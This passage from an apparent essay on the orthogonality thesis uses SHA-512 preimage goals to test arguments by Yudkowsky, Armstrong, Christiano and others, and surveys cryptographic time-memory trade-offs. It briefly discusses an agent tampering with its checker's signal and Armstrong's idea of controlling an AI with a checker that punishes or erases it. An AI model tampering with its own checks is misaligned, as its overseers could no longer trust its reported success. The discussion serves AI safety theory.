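| Apples both even and odd in number | No | Yes, by thinking | No |
| Zero digest of the universe's state | Almost certainly | No | Hardly |
| Preimage of one random digest | Yes | Yes, with one hash | Yes, in proportion to the tries |

### The payment test as an argument

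Arbital presents the payment test as a story about aliens, but it can also be stated as an argument. Let U be a function that scores outcomes, and take two agents with the same computing power, information and materials. One pursues a high U for pay, and the other wants a high U for its own sake.

1. The paid agent looks for policies that lead to a high U, as well as its abilities and equipment allow.
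2. To do this it must work out how high U would be under a given policy, and which policies make it high. These are questions of fact, and the answers don't depend on why the agent is asking.
3. Some possible agent can therefore carry out the same search and act on the results because it wants a high U.
4. Wanting a high U for its own sake doesn't burden this agent with any significant cost that the paid agent avoids.
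5. So some agent that wants a high U can do about as well as the paid agent.

Yudkowsky supports premise 2 with the philosopher David Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought". How many paperclips a factory will produce is an "is" question, and an agent can answer it without a view on whether paperclips are good. Yudkowsky also suggests that we can think of a paperclip maximiser as asking only "is" questions. On this view, it never considers the value of human life when it takes somebody apart for raw materials, so it doesn't disagree with us about that value.

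Premise 3 is only that a suitable agent exists somewhere among the possible designs. Premise 4 is the most doubtful, and most of the serious objections to the strong form are objections to this premise.

None of the premises establishes that a high U is achievable. Suppose each agent can make 2⁹⁵ tries at a SHA-512 preimage, about as many hashes as the Bitcoin network computes in a year. Each has about a 3 in 10¹²⁶ chance of success, assuming nobody finds a shortcut. Neither agent has a realistic chance, so the success claim fails badly for this goal. The parity claim still holds, because wanting the preimage hasn't put the second agent at any disadvantage.

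The parity claim would also hold if SHA-512 turned out to have a serious flaw, because both agents could look for the flaw and use it. So the hardness assumption matters to the success claim but not to the parity claim. It also matters to the payment test, because the test shows only what people could do at present. We can't find a preimage for any reward, which is decent evidence that the goal is hard, but a superintelligent version of us might know some mathematics that we don't.

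However, the preimage goal gives very little support to premise 4. If all agents fail at it, we can't compare their performance to find out whether wanting a goal is a handicap. For that, we'd need a goal on which agents can do better or worse.

### How the aliens should pay

The details of the payment matter more than the story suggests, because the payment can itself help an agent make paperclips. One of the rewards Yudkowsky mentions is a galaxy's worth of resources for every paperclip. After its first success, the paid agent could use those resources to build many more paperclip factories. An agent that made paperclips because it valued them wouldn't get the galaxy, so the paid agent would do better because it was richer, not because of its motives.

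Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, suggested in 2024 imagining that the payment arrives in the far future, perhaps in another universe, because the belief in a payment would then work more like a final goal. This change also stops the paid agent from investing its earnings in more paperclips.

A paid agent that weighs costs against expected earnings will try a random candidate for a preimage only if the reward is worth at least 2⁵¹² times the cost of a try. Even if each try used only the energy needed to erase one bit, the aliens couldn't pay that much, so the paid agent would refuse to search by brute force, though it might still look for a mathematical flaw. An agent that wanted only the preimage would try brute force anyway, which would make it very slightly more likely to succeed than the paid agent. This is consistent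 with Yudkowsky's claim that the agent that wants a goal can be "at least that good" at achieving it.

Taylor accepts that the paperclip story basically works but thinks it relies on replacing a strange desire with a strange belief. We find it awkward to imagine wanting paperclips for their own sake, so Yudkowsky asks us to imagine believing that aliens will pay for them. But an intelligent agent revises its beliefs. It may change its mind about which aliens are honest or what they would count as a paperclip, and its behaviour will then change.

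If final goals changed in a similar way, more intelligent agents would tend to want different things. Her argument is weak for the preimage goal, because the mathematical definition of SHA-512 settles what counts as a preimage. It is stronger for the digest of the universe, because if physicists replaced quantum mechanics with a better theory, the agent would have to decide what "the quantum state of the universe" had meant.

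### What would refute the parity claim

To refute the parity claim, a critic needs a goal that a paid agent achieves substantially better than any equally equipped agent that wants it for its own sake. One incompetent paperclip maximiser isn't enough, because the claim is only that some possible design does well. Yudkowsky's example of a refutation is an agent that can keep wanting paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they are.

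A capable agent that cares only about SHA-512 preimages can do open-ended mathematics if that is a good way to find flaws in hash functions. A flaw in SHA-512 is the best hope of finding a preimage, and mathematicians often make discoveries while working on something else because it interests them. Such an agent might seem too narrow-minded to work this way. Yudkowsky considers a similar objection, that an agent that cares only about paperclips won't study electromagnetism. He replies that whoever raises it is claiming to know a better way of making paperclips than the agent does.

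Even if real curiosity works better than deciding to act curious, an agent paid to find preimages has the same problem as one that wants them, because the paid agent is interested in the money. Curiosity undermines the parity claim only if an agent can be really curious while working for pay but not while wanting preimages.

Goals about the agent's own motives are a more certain source of counterexamples. One such goal is that nobody should have this very goal as a final goal. A paid agent satisfies it from the start, while an agent that wants it for its own sake can satisfy it only by changing its mind or destroying itself. The broader goal that nobody should want anything for its own sake doesn't work as a counterexample, because the paid agent has a final goal too. Yudkowsky sets aside goals that dictate how an agent must think, and Stuart Armstrong's restricted thesis in *General purpose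 intelligence* leaves out goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. Hash targets don't need this exception, because a string is a preimage whatever the motives of the agent that found it.

### Is the strong form true by definition?

The strong form of the thesis is that pursuing a goal involves no extra difficulty "above and beyond the computational tractability of that goal". A critic might suspect that this phrase makes the thesis impossible to refute, because whenever agents are bad at pursuing some goal, a defender can reply that the goal must be less tractable than it looked.

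The payment test measures tractability by how well a paid agent can do. The reply would be empty if tractability instead meant how well agents that want the goal can do. If a paid agent could make a trillion paperclips a year and the best equally equipped agent that wanted paperclips could make only a million, the goal would be tractable and the strong form would be false.

As a further safeguard, Yudkowsky counts only the search for actions, which he calls the object-level search, towards a goal's difficulty. Let S(U) be the computation needed for that search, and let K(U) be the computation needed to keep wanting U and to build successors that want it too. An agent that wants U needs S(U) + K(U). An agent that is paid to pursue U but has its own final goal V needs S(U) + K(V). Because tractability includes only S(U), the strong form is a substantive claim that K(U) adds no special difficulty.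 If tractability also included K(U), the strong form would be the tautology that the agent needs as much computation as it needs.

For the preimage goal, S(U) is so large that almost any K(U) would make no visible difference to the outcome. A large K(U) would still count against the strong form, for example if agents that wanted preimages reliably lost interest after a century while paid agents kept working, however hopeless the search.

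It isn't always clear what counts as part of the object-level search, because building a successor is also an external action. An agent searching for a preimage over millions of years would probably build other machines to help, and would have to make sure they really searched. A paid agent would need helpers too, and would have to stop them from mining bitcoin instead. Comparing the two agents settles most such cases, because a difficulty that both face belongs to the task, and only a difficulty that comes from wanting U counts against the thesis.

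An exchange under Taylor's post shows how easily the exemption can expand. Taylor had argued partly from undecidable statements, which a given set of axioms can neither prove nor refute. A commenter asked whether the tractability clause already covered them, since a goal is itself undecidable if the best way to achieve it depends on an undecidable statement. That seems right when the statement affects which actions work, because an agent paid to pursue the goal would face the same obstacle. But the clause wouldn't cover a case in which thinking about the statement changed what the agent wanted.

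### Geraschenko's objections

Anton Geraschenko (2016) made a related charge of triviality in the comments on Arbital, but he was criticizing the phrase "any kind of goal". He worried that people defend a "true-but-useless" version of orthogonality and then use a version that is useful but implausible, perhaps without noticing the switch.

His test case was an agent with circular preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Such an agent might pay a little for each swap and end up where it started with less money. Defenders of orthogonality had told him that such preferences don't count as goals. He thought that a better understanding of intelligence would probably rule out other goals too. If "goal" means whatever a powerful agent can want, the thesis is a tautology. If it means everything that our present understanding allows, he thought the thesis was unlikely to be true.

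Yudkowsky answered that all the arguments he knew of that rely on orthogonality still work if we consider only agents without circular preferences, because a friendly agent and a paperclip maximiser should both still be possible. He conceded that one of his arguments for the thesis, that there are so many possible minds, would prove too much on its own. Geraschenko compared that argument to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers.

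Yudkowsky's answer preserves the practical uses of the thesis but leaves open Geraschenko's question about the range of possible goals. The payment test doesn't answer it either, because it is hard to say what paying someone to satisfy circular preferences would mean. By contrast, the goal of finding a hash preimage is consistent and precise, so we can exclude it from the success claim without changing the definition of a goal.

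Geraschenko was also the Arbital commenter who distinguished achieving a goal from holding it, though he admitted that he didn't understand what the argument from tractability was supposed to show. A preimage agent illustrates his distinction. To give it the goal, its designers need only a short program that states the target and a connection between that program and the agent's decisions, even though the goal may be impossible to achieve.

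His point is a fair criticism of anyone who argues that paperclips must be easy to want because they are easy to make. The argument needs premise 4 to connect the two claims. Yudkowsky separately supports that premise, partly by observing that a paperclip maximiser would refuse to change its goal because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. Geraschenko replied that wanting to keep a goal doesn't show that an agent can become arbitrarily powerful while keeping it.

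### Christiano's efficiency standard

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was the commenter who thought Yudkowsky was far too confident. Arbital let readers vote on how probable a claim was, and the high probabilities they gave orthogonality surprised Christiano (2015). He asked whether "arbitrarily powerful" agents were supposed to include a stupid search with unlimited computing power, or whether they also had to be efficient.

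Whether an agent can find a preimage of a hash target depends on its computing power. With unlimited computing power, a few lines of code that try every string in order will find a preimage if one exists, so the agent needs almost no intelligence. Within physical limits, that program has no realistic chance of success. Christiano preferred the reading that requires efficiency, since any physical system probably has limited resources. On that reading, he called 99 per cent confidence "clearly crazy".

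Yudkowsky then proposed his 95 per cent standard, and Christiano answered with the stricter one, which he called asymptotic equivalence. Christiano thought 99 per cent confidence in orthogonality was much too high even under a 50 per cent standard, though he would then call orthogonality at least "very likely".

An agent that always wastes 4 per cent of its resources on protecting its goal passes Yudkowsky's standard but never Christiano's. An agent whose waste falls from 40 per cent to 4 per cent to 0.4 per cent and so on passes Christiano's standard because it approaches full efficiency, although it fails Yudkowsky's at first.

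Christiano didn't think a loss of 5 per cent would be a disaster. He imagined two projects racing to take over the world, with productivity that varies randomly by about a factor of two. A project with a 5 per cent handicap would still have about a 48 per cent chance of being more productive. He preferred the stricter standard because people too easily persuade themselves that an approach is 10 per cent as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001 per cent.

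For a preimage search, almost any standard leads to the same conclusion. Wasting 5 per cent of the tries reduces an already minute chance of success by 5 per cent, which is equivalent to making the digest less than a tenth of a bit longer. Wasting half the tries is equivalent to adding one bit to the digest's 512.

Most of the inefficiencies that worried Christiano would also affect preimage agents less than others. He suggested that some useful algorithms might naturally optimise what the agent senses, and that redirecting them towards the outside world might use a constant fraction of the agent's resources. A preimage goal needs little redirection, because a program can check every candidate inside the machine. The main risk is that the agent would learn to care about the checker's signal and tamper with the checker. Christiano also expected complex goals to take more resources than simple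 ones, and thought orthogonality much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips. A preimage goal is a poor test of this, because a preimage is very simple to describe, even though it is hard to find.

### Taylor's reading in terms of code length

Taylor took the strong form to imply something about the length of programs. On her reading, the code for an agent with a given intelligence and goal should be about as long as the code for the intelligence plus the code for the goal, plus a constant:

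K(agent) ≈ K(intelligence) + K(goal) + c

Here K is the length of the shortest program that performs the task. She was interested in code length partly because she expected agents with shorter programs to be more likely to arise.

A preimage goal does very well by this measure. A program for SHA-512 takes up a few kilobytes, and a random target adds 64 bytes. Specifying the goal of finding a preimage might take less code than specifying the goal of making paperclips, which requires a definition of a paperclip.

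But code length ignores running time, so it doesn't capture the difficulty that Yudkowsky's tractability clause is about. A program that tries every string in order is very short, and it would eventually print a preimage. A solution that takes 2⁵¹² steps to find can therefore have the same K as one that takes a second. Taylor's formula gives the amount of code an agent needs to have the goal, but not how well the agent will achieve it.

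The formula is also close to the single-planner claim. If one planner accepts any goal as input, adding a goal takes only the code for that goal and a little more to connect it to the planner. Yudkowsky's thesis allows a different design for each goal, and those designs may not all divide neatly into a planner and a goal.

Taylor thinks the strong form is false, partly because a goal can reuse parts of the mind that holds it, which makes some combinations of mind and goal shorter than the formula predicts. For instance, an agent that already used SHA-512 to protect its messages would need only the 64-byte target to acquire a preimage goal. This is a good objection if the strong form says that no goal fits a given mind more naturally than any other. It is weaker against the parity claim, because a shorter description for one goal doesn't show that another goal handicaps the agent that wants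 it.

Taylor also took the thesis to be about whether agents with limited intelligence can have any computationally tractable goal. A commenter asked why tractability should matter, since people often want things they can't achieve and sometimes plan ways to bring them within reach. Taylor answered that tractability was Yudkowsky's framing and might be too limited. She had in mind cases like an animal that can't do mathematics and so can't value mathematical beauty as a mathematician does. The commenter replied that this was about understanding a goal and had nothing to do with computing which actions would achieve it.

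A preimage differs from mathematical beauty because a fairly simple program can represent the target and recognise a solution, so even an agent of modest intelligence can have the goal. The commenter's point therefore fits hash targets well, and Bostrom's version of the thesis already allows for agents with goals they can't achieve.

### What the exemption costs the argument about AI risk

Yudkowsky uses orthogonality to support the practical claims that it is possible to build a nice AI and that it is possible to fail and get an AI that won't become nice on its own. The second claim needs only some harmful goals that a capable agent can pursue efficiently, such as making paperclips or anything else that uses up a lot of matter and energy. Exempting preimages from the success claim doesn't exempt any of these goals. Even an agent that seeks preimages could do enormous damage by gathering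 resources for a search that never succeeds.

Intractability also matters less for most practical goals, because they allow partial success. Finding the best layout for a paperclip factory may be infeasible, but a factory with a nearly optimal layout still produces plenty of paperclips. However, a string whose digest matches 500 of the 512 target bits is useless to an agent that wants a preimage.

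The exemption could matter more for the claim about nice AI. Arbital says the thesis covers niceness only to the extent that we could say how to be nice if somebody paid us a billion dollars, and could name something physically achievable to do. If part of what we value were intractable, the thesis wouldn't imply that an AI could achieve it. But we already know many achievable ways to be nice to people, such as curing their diseases.

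The stronger complaint from critics of the risk argument is that the thesis establishes too little. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* argues that the variety of possible minds shows only that logic and physics rule out almost no combination of intelligence and motivation. A participant in the debate over *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial* objects that this is compatible with any probability of an AI having bad goals, from 0 to 1. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* calls the possibility claim "trivially true" and says that in practice people use the thesis to argue for something else, assuming that an unintelligent AI will acquire a silly goal and keep it while becoming far more intelligent.

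These critics are right that the possibility claim doesn't show which goals an AI will probably have. Under the strong form, a harmful goal also needn't make an agent less capable, which removes one reason to expect such agents to fail. To estimate how likely such agents are, we need evidence about how developers train AI systems and how the systems' goals change as they become more capable.

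## Armstrong's challenge to name an impossible goal

In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, then a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defends a restricted orthogonality thesis. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is "of feasible complexity" and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. Anyone who denies this, he says, must think that some goal G meets seven conditions. In an earlier draft, he also says that until somebody names such a goal and gives strong arguments that it meets the conditions, we can treat the thesis as established for agents that could exist in theory.

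Finding a preimage looks like a good candidate. Suppose again that somebody hashes a random string with SHA-512 and gives the digest to an agent that already exists. The table paraphrases Armstrong's conditions and shows whether this goal meets each one, assuming SHA-512 has no exploitable flaw. Most of the answers depend on whether an "efficient" agent is good at achieving G or is generally capable and wants G.

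| What must be true of G | If "efficient" means good at achieving G | If "efficient" means generally capable while wanting G |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world | True | False |
| 2. A designer who shares goal G and has unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one | True | False |
| 3. A highly motivated human society with a million years, huge resources and great knowledge of AI would fail to design one | True | False |
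| 4. A rich and highly motivated human society would fail to achieve G itself | True | True |
| 5. Any alien society would fail too | True | True |
| 6. No course of reinforcement learning could train a highly efficient agent to pursue G | True | False |
| 7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce such an agent | True | False |

Armstrong found the fourth condition especially hard to believe because it "seems to run counter to everything we know about human nature". He was presumably thinking of what people will do when they badly want something. A preimage goal meets the condition for a mathematical reason. If the whole Bitcoin network could compute SHA-512 hashes at its present speed, it would have about a 3 in 10¹²⁰ chance of finding a preimage in a million years.

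This doesn't settle the other conditions, because Armstrong derives the later ones from the first and the derivation doesn't work in reverse. A society that achieved G would itself be an efficient agent with goal G, so if no such agent can exist, no society can achieve G. But a capable society can want a preimage and still fail to find one.

Under the condition about reinforcement learning, in which a trainer rewards an agent for good results, every possible course of training would have to fail. Training would fail if the trainer rewarded only full preimages, because the agent would never get a reward and would learn nothing. But a trainer could start with 20-bit digests, whose preimages take about a million tries to find, and gradually lengthen them. The agent might end up wanting short digests, or the reward itself, though it's hard to see why every such attempt would have to fail.

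### What Armstrong means by "efficient"

Armstrong uses "efficient" and "intelligent" interchangeably to mean able to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. His test is whether an agent "can effectively achieve its goals in general situations". Taken literally, this test would make the preimage agent unintelligent, because it doesn't achieve its only final goal in any situation. This would be true even if the agent could run a company, design chips and prove new theorems in pursuit of a preimage.

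Armstrong can't have meant that, because he allows for hopeless goals. In a footnote to the restricted thesis, he says that even a logically impossible goal, such as disproving modus ponens within classical logic, is a perfectly good goal for an intelligence. (Modus ponens is the rule that lets us infer B from A and "if A then B".) The agent would quickly see that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do. If an intelligent agent can have that goal, it can also have the goal of finding a preimage, which almost certainly exists.

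Both passages can be read as using a comparative standard. Armstrong imagines a designer making an agent that is "maximally effective" at accomplishing a goal in our world. An agent can be as effective as possible even when the best possible chance of success is tiny. On this reading, the preimage goal doesn't meet the first condition, so it doesn't refute the thesis, but the thesis no longer implies that the agent will achieve its goal.

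Armstrong's account of motivation also points towards general capability. He suggests that the human society in the third condition might be responding to a truthful, powerful being that promises great goods if people design an algorithm with goal G and destruction if they fail. The being adds that nobody will ever run the algorithm. It asks only for a design, whereas the aliens in Yudkowsky's payment test pay for results. If people could build highly capable AI at all, they could plausibly satisfy the being by designing a capable agent that wants preimages, but they would never earn the aliens' reward.

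### Feasible complexity and a sealed goal

Armstrong uses the phrase "of feasible complexity" to exclude goals so complicated that having them would cripple the agent. His examples are a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, and one that takes the agent twenty years to look up each time. A defender might hope that the phrase also excludes finding preimages, but Armstrong doesn't mention goals that are easy to understand and hard to achieve.

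A preimage goal takes very little code to describe, and a processor can test a candidate in about a microsecond. The goal also doesn't refer to the agent's intelligence, so neither of Armstrong's restrictions excludes it.

The restriction does exclude, or nearly exclude, a goal that looks very similar. Suppose somebody writes an instruction, such as "build a lighthouse on this island", adds 512 random bits, computes the digest y of the whole text, and destroys the text. The agent's final goal is to bring about whatever the text asked for. This goal takes hardly any more space to write down than the preimage goal, but the agent has no way to score an outcome. It could recognise the text by checking its digest against y, but without the text, it could build a lighthouse and not know whether it had succeeded.

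Without the random bits, the agent could hash likely instructions until one matched, and a machine as fast as a modern Bitcoin miner could hash a billion of them in about three microseconds. The goal also has to refer to the specific text its author hashed, because other texts share the digest. If there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ meaningful texts of some length, about 2⁴⁸⁸ of them have digest y, and they describe many different things.

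An agent with a sealed goal may still be able to pursue it. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* includes an AI whose final goal is to realise the values described in an envelope. The AI doesn't know at first what the envelope contains, but it can assign probabilities to different hypotheses. *Superintelligence 21*, part of an online reading guide to the book, explains that such an AI would act on its best understanding of the goal while trying to learn more. The agent with the digest could likewise study what people tend to write, or question the author. If the author has died and left no clues, the agent may always have to act on its first guesses.

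Armstrong's wording excludes this goal because the agent would need far longer than twenty years to check what its goal is. His reason for the restriction applies less clearly, since an agent that acts sensibly on good guesses could still function as an intelligent being.

The difference between the two goals also affects how someone might build the agents. Armstrong's draft suggests combining a capable AI that values its own survival above everything else with a simple program that checks whether the goal is being met and punishes or erases the AI if it isn't. For a preimage goal, the checker only has to compute one hash, but for a sealed goal it could not determine success any better than the AI could. Even for the preimage goal, a checker that punished every failure would punish the AI whatever it did, so it would be better to promise a reward for success.

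### A designer with unlimited resources

Armstrong supports his thesis with a thought experiment. He imagines a super-agent like AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run, designing an AI that could exist in our world and would accomplish the super-agent's goals. If the super-agent would succeed, then the AI it designs is a possible arrangement of ordinary matter, so such an AI can exist even though its designer can't.

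Suppose the goal is to find a preimage of one particular digest, which the designer knows in advance. The designer tries strings in order until it finds a preimage x, then writes x into the agent's memory. If x is 1,024 bits long, it takes up 128 bytes. Once switched on, the agent achieves its goal by printing x. The first two conditions are therefore false for a fixed digest, even if "efficient" means good at achieving G. The conditions about training and evolution are also false, because some possible course of rewards would happen to teach an agent to print x.

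The third condition is still true on that reading, because a human society can't write x into an agent without finding x. Armstrong distinguishes agents that can exist in theory from agents that we could build, and for the second kind he claims only that high intelligence constrains their goals extremely little. A fixed hash target shows that an agent can exist in theory even if we don't know how to build it, since the successful agent differs from one we could build by 128 bytes that nobody knows.

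It may seem like cheating to give the agent the answer. But designers routinely give agents useful knowledge, such as a library of chess openings, and it would be hard to draw a line between knowledge that helps an agent find an answer and knowledge that contains it. A critic does better to draw the target at random after the designer has finished. The difference is in the order of two phrases:

- For every digest y that has a preimage, there is an agent that prints a preimage of y.
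- There is an agent that, for most randomly drawn digests y, prints a preimage of y.

In symbols, the order changes from ∀y ∃A to ∃A ∀y, with "most" in place of "every". Under the first order, each digest y can have its own agent A with the answer built in. Under the second, the same agent has to handle digests that its designer never saw. The assumption that the hash function is one-way rules out only an efficient agent of the second kind.

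### Rogaway on what nobody knows

Cryptographers have the same trouble with built-in answers when they try to define a secure hash function. There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 strings of at most n bits and only 2ⁿ digests of n bits, so two of those strings must have the same digest. A short, fast program that prints such a pair therefore exists for any fixed hash function, so no fixed function is collision-resistant if that requires that no efficient collision finder exist. Rogaway (2007) calls this the "foundations-of-hashing dilemma" in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*. *A footnote on collision-resistance*, a cryptography blog post, points out that people who call SHA-512 collision-resistant mean that, as far as we know, no human being knows the program.

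The traditional solution is to define collision resistance for a large family of functions and use a random public key to choose one after fixing the attacker. A collision search has no target digest that could be chosen later, so the function has to be chosen later instead. Rogaway finds this artificial as an account of SHA-1, since NIST never said it had picked the function at random from a family. Another option is to use a function with adjustable digest length and require one fixed program to find collisions at every length, since a finite program can't store a collision for each of infinitely many lengths.

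Rogaway proposes changing the theorems so that they give an explicit method for converting any attack on a system, such as a digital signature scheme, into a collision finder. Security proofs usually show only that if an efficient attack exists, so does an efficient program that finds collisions. For a fixed hash function this is uninformative, because the program exists anyway. With an explicit method, anybody who knows how to break the system also knows how to find collisions, so as long as nobody can find collisions, nobody can break the system.

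The same approach works for agents with a fixed hash target. Anyone who could build an agent that prints a preimage of y could find the preimage by running the agent. So building a successful agent is at least as hard as achieving its goal, and the fact that such an agent exists doesn't help anyone build it.

### How far stored tables help with new targets

A designer who doesn't know the target can store answers for many possible targets. A complete table for 256-bit digests would have about 2²⁵⁶ entries of 256 bits each. At one bit per atom, it would use about a third of the atoms in the observable universe's ordinary matter, if they were all hydrogen. A designer can get by with much less storage than a complete table requires.

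Hellman (1980), in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, showed how to find one solution among N candidates in about N^(2/3) steps with about N^(2/3) stored entries, after N steps of preparation. He developed the method to break ciphers, but it applies to any one-way function that behaves like a random one.

The method uses chains. Suppose f maps the candidates to one another, and applying it repeatedly gives the chain 3 → 8 → 1 → 6 → 9. The designer stores only the two ends, 3 and 9. The agent receives the target 1 and has to find an input that f maps to 1. It applies f to the target and gets 6, then 9, which it recognises as the end of a chain. It then recomputes the chain from the start, getting 3, 8, 1. Since 8 came just before 1, it is a preimage of 1. Longer chains save more memory but take longer to recompute.

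Chains can also merge. If f maps two inputs to the same output, the chains containing them are identical from then on, and part of the table is wasted. For a table of m chains with t steps each, enlarging the table helps little once m × t² reaches about N. Hellman therefore uses many small tables, each with a slightly different version of f, so that chains that merge in one table don't also merge in another. He uses N^(1/3) tables, each with N^(1/3) chains of N^(1/3) steps. This requires storing N^(2/3) pairs of endpoints, and searching all the tables takes about N^(2/3) steps.

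He tested this on a cut-down cipher with 1,024 keys, using 20 tables of ten chains with ten steps each. Each table covered between 6.8 and 9.1 per cent of the keys, and together they covered 81.3 per cent. Occasional false alarms, when a target leads to the end of a chain that doesn't contain its preimage, add at most 50 per cent to the work.

Hellman's main example was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a US cipher with 2⁵⁶ possible keys. He designed a machine that would cost about $4 million and store about 10¹³ bits on 10,000 magnetic tapes. That much data would now fit on one large disk. After taking about a year to prepare its tables, the machine could find 100 keys a day for roughly $10 each, compared with an estimated $5,000 each by exhaustive search.

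| | N = 2⁵⁶ | N = 2²⁵⁶ | N = 2⁵¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force, steps per target | 2⁵⁶ | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁵¹² |
| Hellman's preparation, steps | 2⁵⁶ | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁵¹² |
| Hellman's search, steps per target | 2³⁷ | 2¹⁷¹ | 2³⁴¹ |
| Hellman's tables, stored entries | 2³⁷ | 2¹⁷¹ | 2³⁴¹ |

For a hash function, N is the number of inputs that the tables must cover. The agent will accept any preimage, so about 2²⁵⁶ inputs are enough for 256-bit digests, however long the original string was. Preparing the tables takes as many steps as a full brute-force search, so they don't help anyone who has to make them first. But Armstrong's designer has unlimited resources and can still make them.

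With the designer's help, 256-bit targets are close to achievable. The tables would contain about 1.2 × 10⁵⁴ bits, which at one bit per hydrogen atom would take slightly more than the mass of Jupiter. Finding a preimage would then take about 2.4 × 10⁵¹ steps. If each step used as much energy as a try on today's best mining machines, the search would need the Sun's entire output for about two million years. At the theoretical minimum energy for erasing one bit per step at 3 kelvins, it would need about three minutes of that output. Neither figure includes the energy needed for lookups in tables that massive. Still, SHA-256 is a poor choice for a critic who wants a goal that defeats Armstrong's designer.

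SHA-512 is a safer choice. Hellman's tables would need about 6 × 10¹⁰² entries, but the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The designer could use another method, though, and nobody has proved that Hellman's is the best.

In 1990 the computer scientist Andrew Yao proved that if the stored data take up 1/t of the space of a complete table, finding a preimage takes at least about t steps. Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul (2026), in *Dynamic and Optimal Function Inversion in the Small-Time Regime*, report that this is still the best known lower bound and that nobody knows whether it's achievable in general. Their own method reaches it only for very large tables. For N = 2²⁵⁶, it shrinks the table by a factor of at most 32, ignoring constant factors. No known method gives a useful speedup with much less than √N memory.

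If a method reached Yao's limit for N = 2⁵¹², an agent would need 2²⁶⁵ bits of storage, or about two thirds of the atoms, to find a preimage in 2²⁵⁶ steps. So stored tables probably wouldn't let the designer build such an agent at this length. Yao's proof treats the function as a black box, however, so it doesn't rule out a designer finding a flaw in SHA-512 and writing a program that exploits it into the agent. The critic's case therefore still depends on a strong form of the hardness assumption, that no program small enough to exist in our universe can invert the function, even one that no human could ever discover.

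Hellman assumed that the function behaves randomly. Fiat and Naor later devised a method that works for every function using N^(3/4) steps and N^(3/4) memory, as *Data Structures Meet Cryptography* (2019) explains. For N = 2²⁵⁶, that is 2¹⁹² of each. *Improved Time-Space Tradeoffs for 3SUM-Indexing* (2025) describes a further improvement for cases where memory is scarcer than time. Small tables help quantum computers less. According to *Tight Quantum Time-Space Tradeoffs for Function Inversion* (2020), even about √N of stored quantum information doesn't speed up Grover's algorithm, so an agent with 2¹²⁸ quantum bits of prepared data would still need roughly 2¹²⁸ steps to hit a 256-bit target.

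A critic can also defeat the tables by changing the function. People have cracked many passwords with rainbow tables, a variant of Hellman's method that is practical because most passwords are short. Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul point out that a strong hash function with long digests doesn't help if there are few possible inputs. This is one reason websites "salt" passwords by adding a random string to each one before hashing it. An attacker would then need a separate set of tables for every possible salt. Hellman noted that a random "indicator" at the start of a message could foil his method.

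Even SHA-256 becomes a good test if somebody draws a 256-bit salt along with the target after the designer has finished. Preparing for 2²⁵⁶ salts and 2²⁵⁶ inputs is like preparing for N = 2⁵¹². The salt ensures that the problem is new to the agent, as the key does in the traditional definition of collision resistance.

### Recognising a goal that an agent never achieves

Whichever goal the critic names, someone must still be able to tell that the agent has it, which Armstrong admits is very tricky. In a footnote, he informally defines something as having a goal if it reaches much the same result however it starts out. A machine that made ice cream whatever its circumstances would presumably have the goal of making ice cream.

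An agent that wants a SHA-512 preimage never gets one, but from many starting positions it does end up with a large collection of power stations and computers. Anyone who applied the footnote mechanically would conclude that the agent wanted power stations. They would also have to deny that anyone could want to disprove modus ponens, although Armstrong says it is possible to want this. The definition works better as one sufficient sign of a goal than as a requirement.

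One participant in an online discussion of Bostrom's book raised the more general problem of distinguishing an agent that wants X and fails to get it from an agent that wants to avoid X. For example, a seeker wants a preimage of y, and an avoider wants nobody ever to find one. Neither ever produces a preimage, so their results are the same.

Their behaviour should differ when the task gets easier. An experimenter could shorten the digest to 40 bits, which a fast mining machine can match in a few milliseconds, or to 70 bits, which would take it about six weeks. An agent that reliably finds these matches from different starting positions satisfies Armstrong's definition for the shorter targets, and it would be natural to say that it is trying to do the same with the full digest. Success at 70 bits doesn't prove this, though, because an agent with some other goal might find the matches for pay.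 And an agent that wants only full preimages has no reason to care about short matches, except as practice.

In another test, which uses the full-length target, the experimenter chooses x, gives the agent the digest of x, and later leaves x in a file that the agent is certain to read. A seeker should print x immediately, while an avoider should delete it. An agent whose goal is just to run computers will keep hashing.

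These tests assume that the agent is reasonably competent. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why some such assumption is necessary. They were studying how an AI might infer people's preferences from their behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour. For every planner p there is an opposite planner, written −p, which does with any reward whatever p would do with the negative of that reward. It follows that

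(−p)(−R) = p(R).

The opposite planner with the opposite reward therefore behaves identically in every situation. An agent that prints the planted x could be a competent seeker, or it could be an avoider that always does what it least wants to do. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't distinguish the two, because reversing two signs barely lengthens the description. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs extra assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation can't supply.

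This problem also arises for achievable goals. A very successful paperclip maker could also be described as an extraordinarily incompetent enemy of paperclips. Most people reject that description because they assume that agents usually do things that help them get what they want. The same assumption is reasonable for a preimage agent that raises money, designs chips and looks for flaws in SHA-512, even though it never finds a preimage.

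An agent's internal structure may provide better evidence than its behaviour. In a simple program, an inspector might find the stored digest, a routine that hashes candidates and compares the results, and another that estimates each plan's chance of producing a match. The agent is a seeker if it then chooses the plan with the highest chance, and an avoider if it chooses the one with the lowest. These parts will be harder to identify in a neural network, where nobody has laid them out separately. Even in a simple program, the label can be a matter of convention. A program that minimises the negative of the chance of a match picks the same plans as one that maximises the chance, so there would be little point in calling it an avoider.

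## Reading an encrypted message with and without the key

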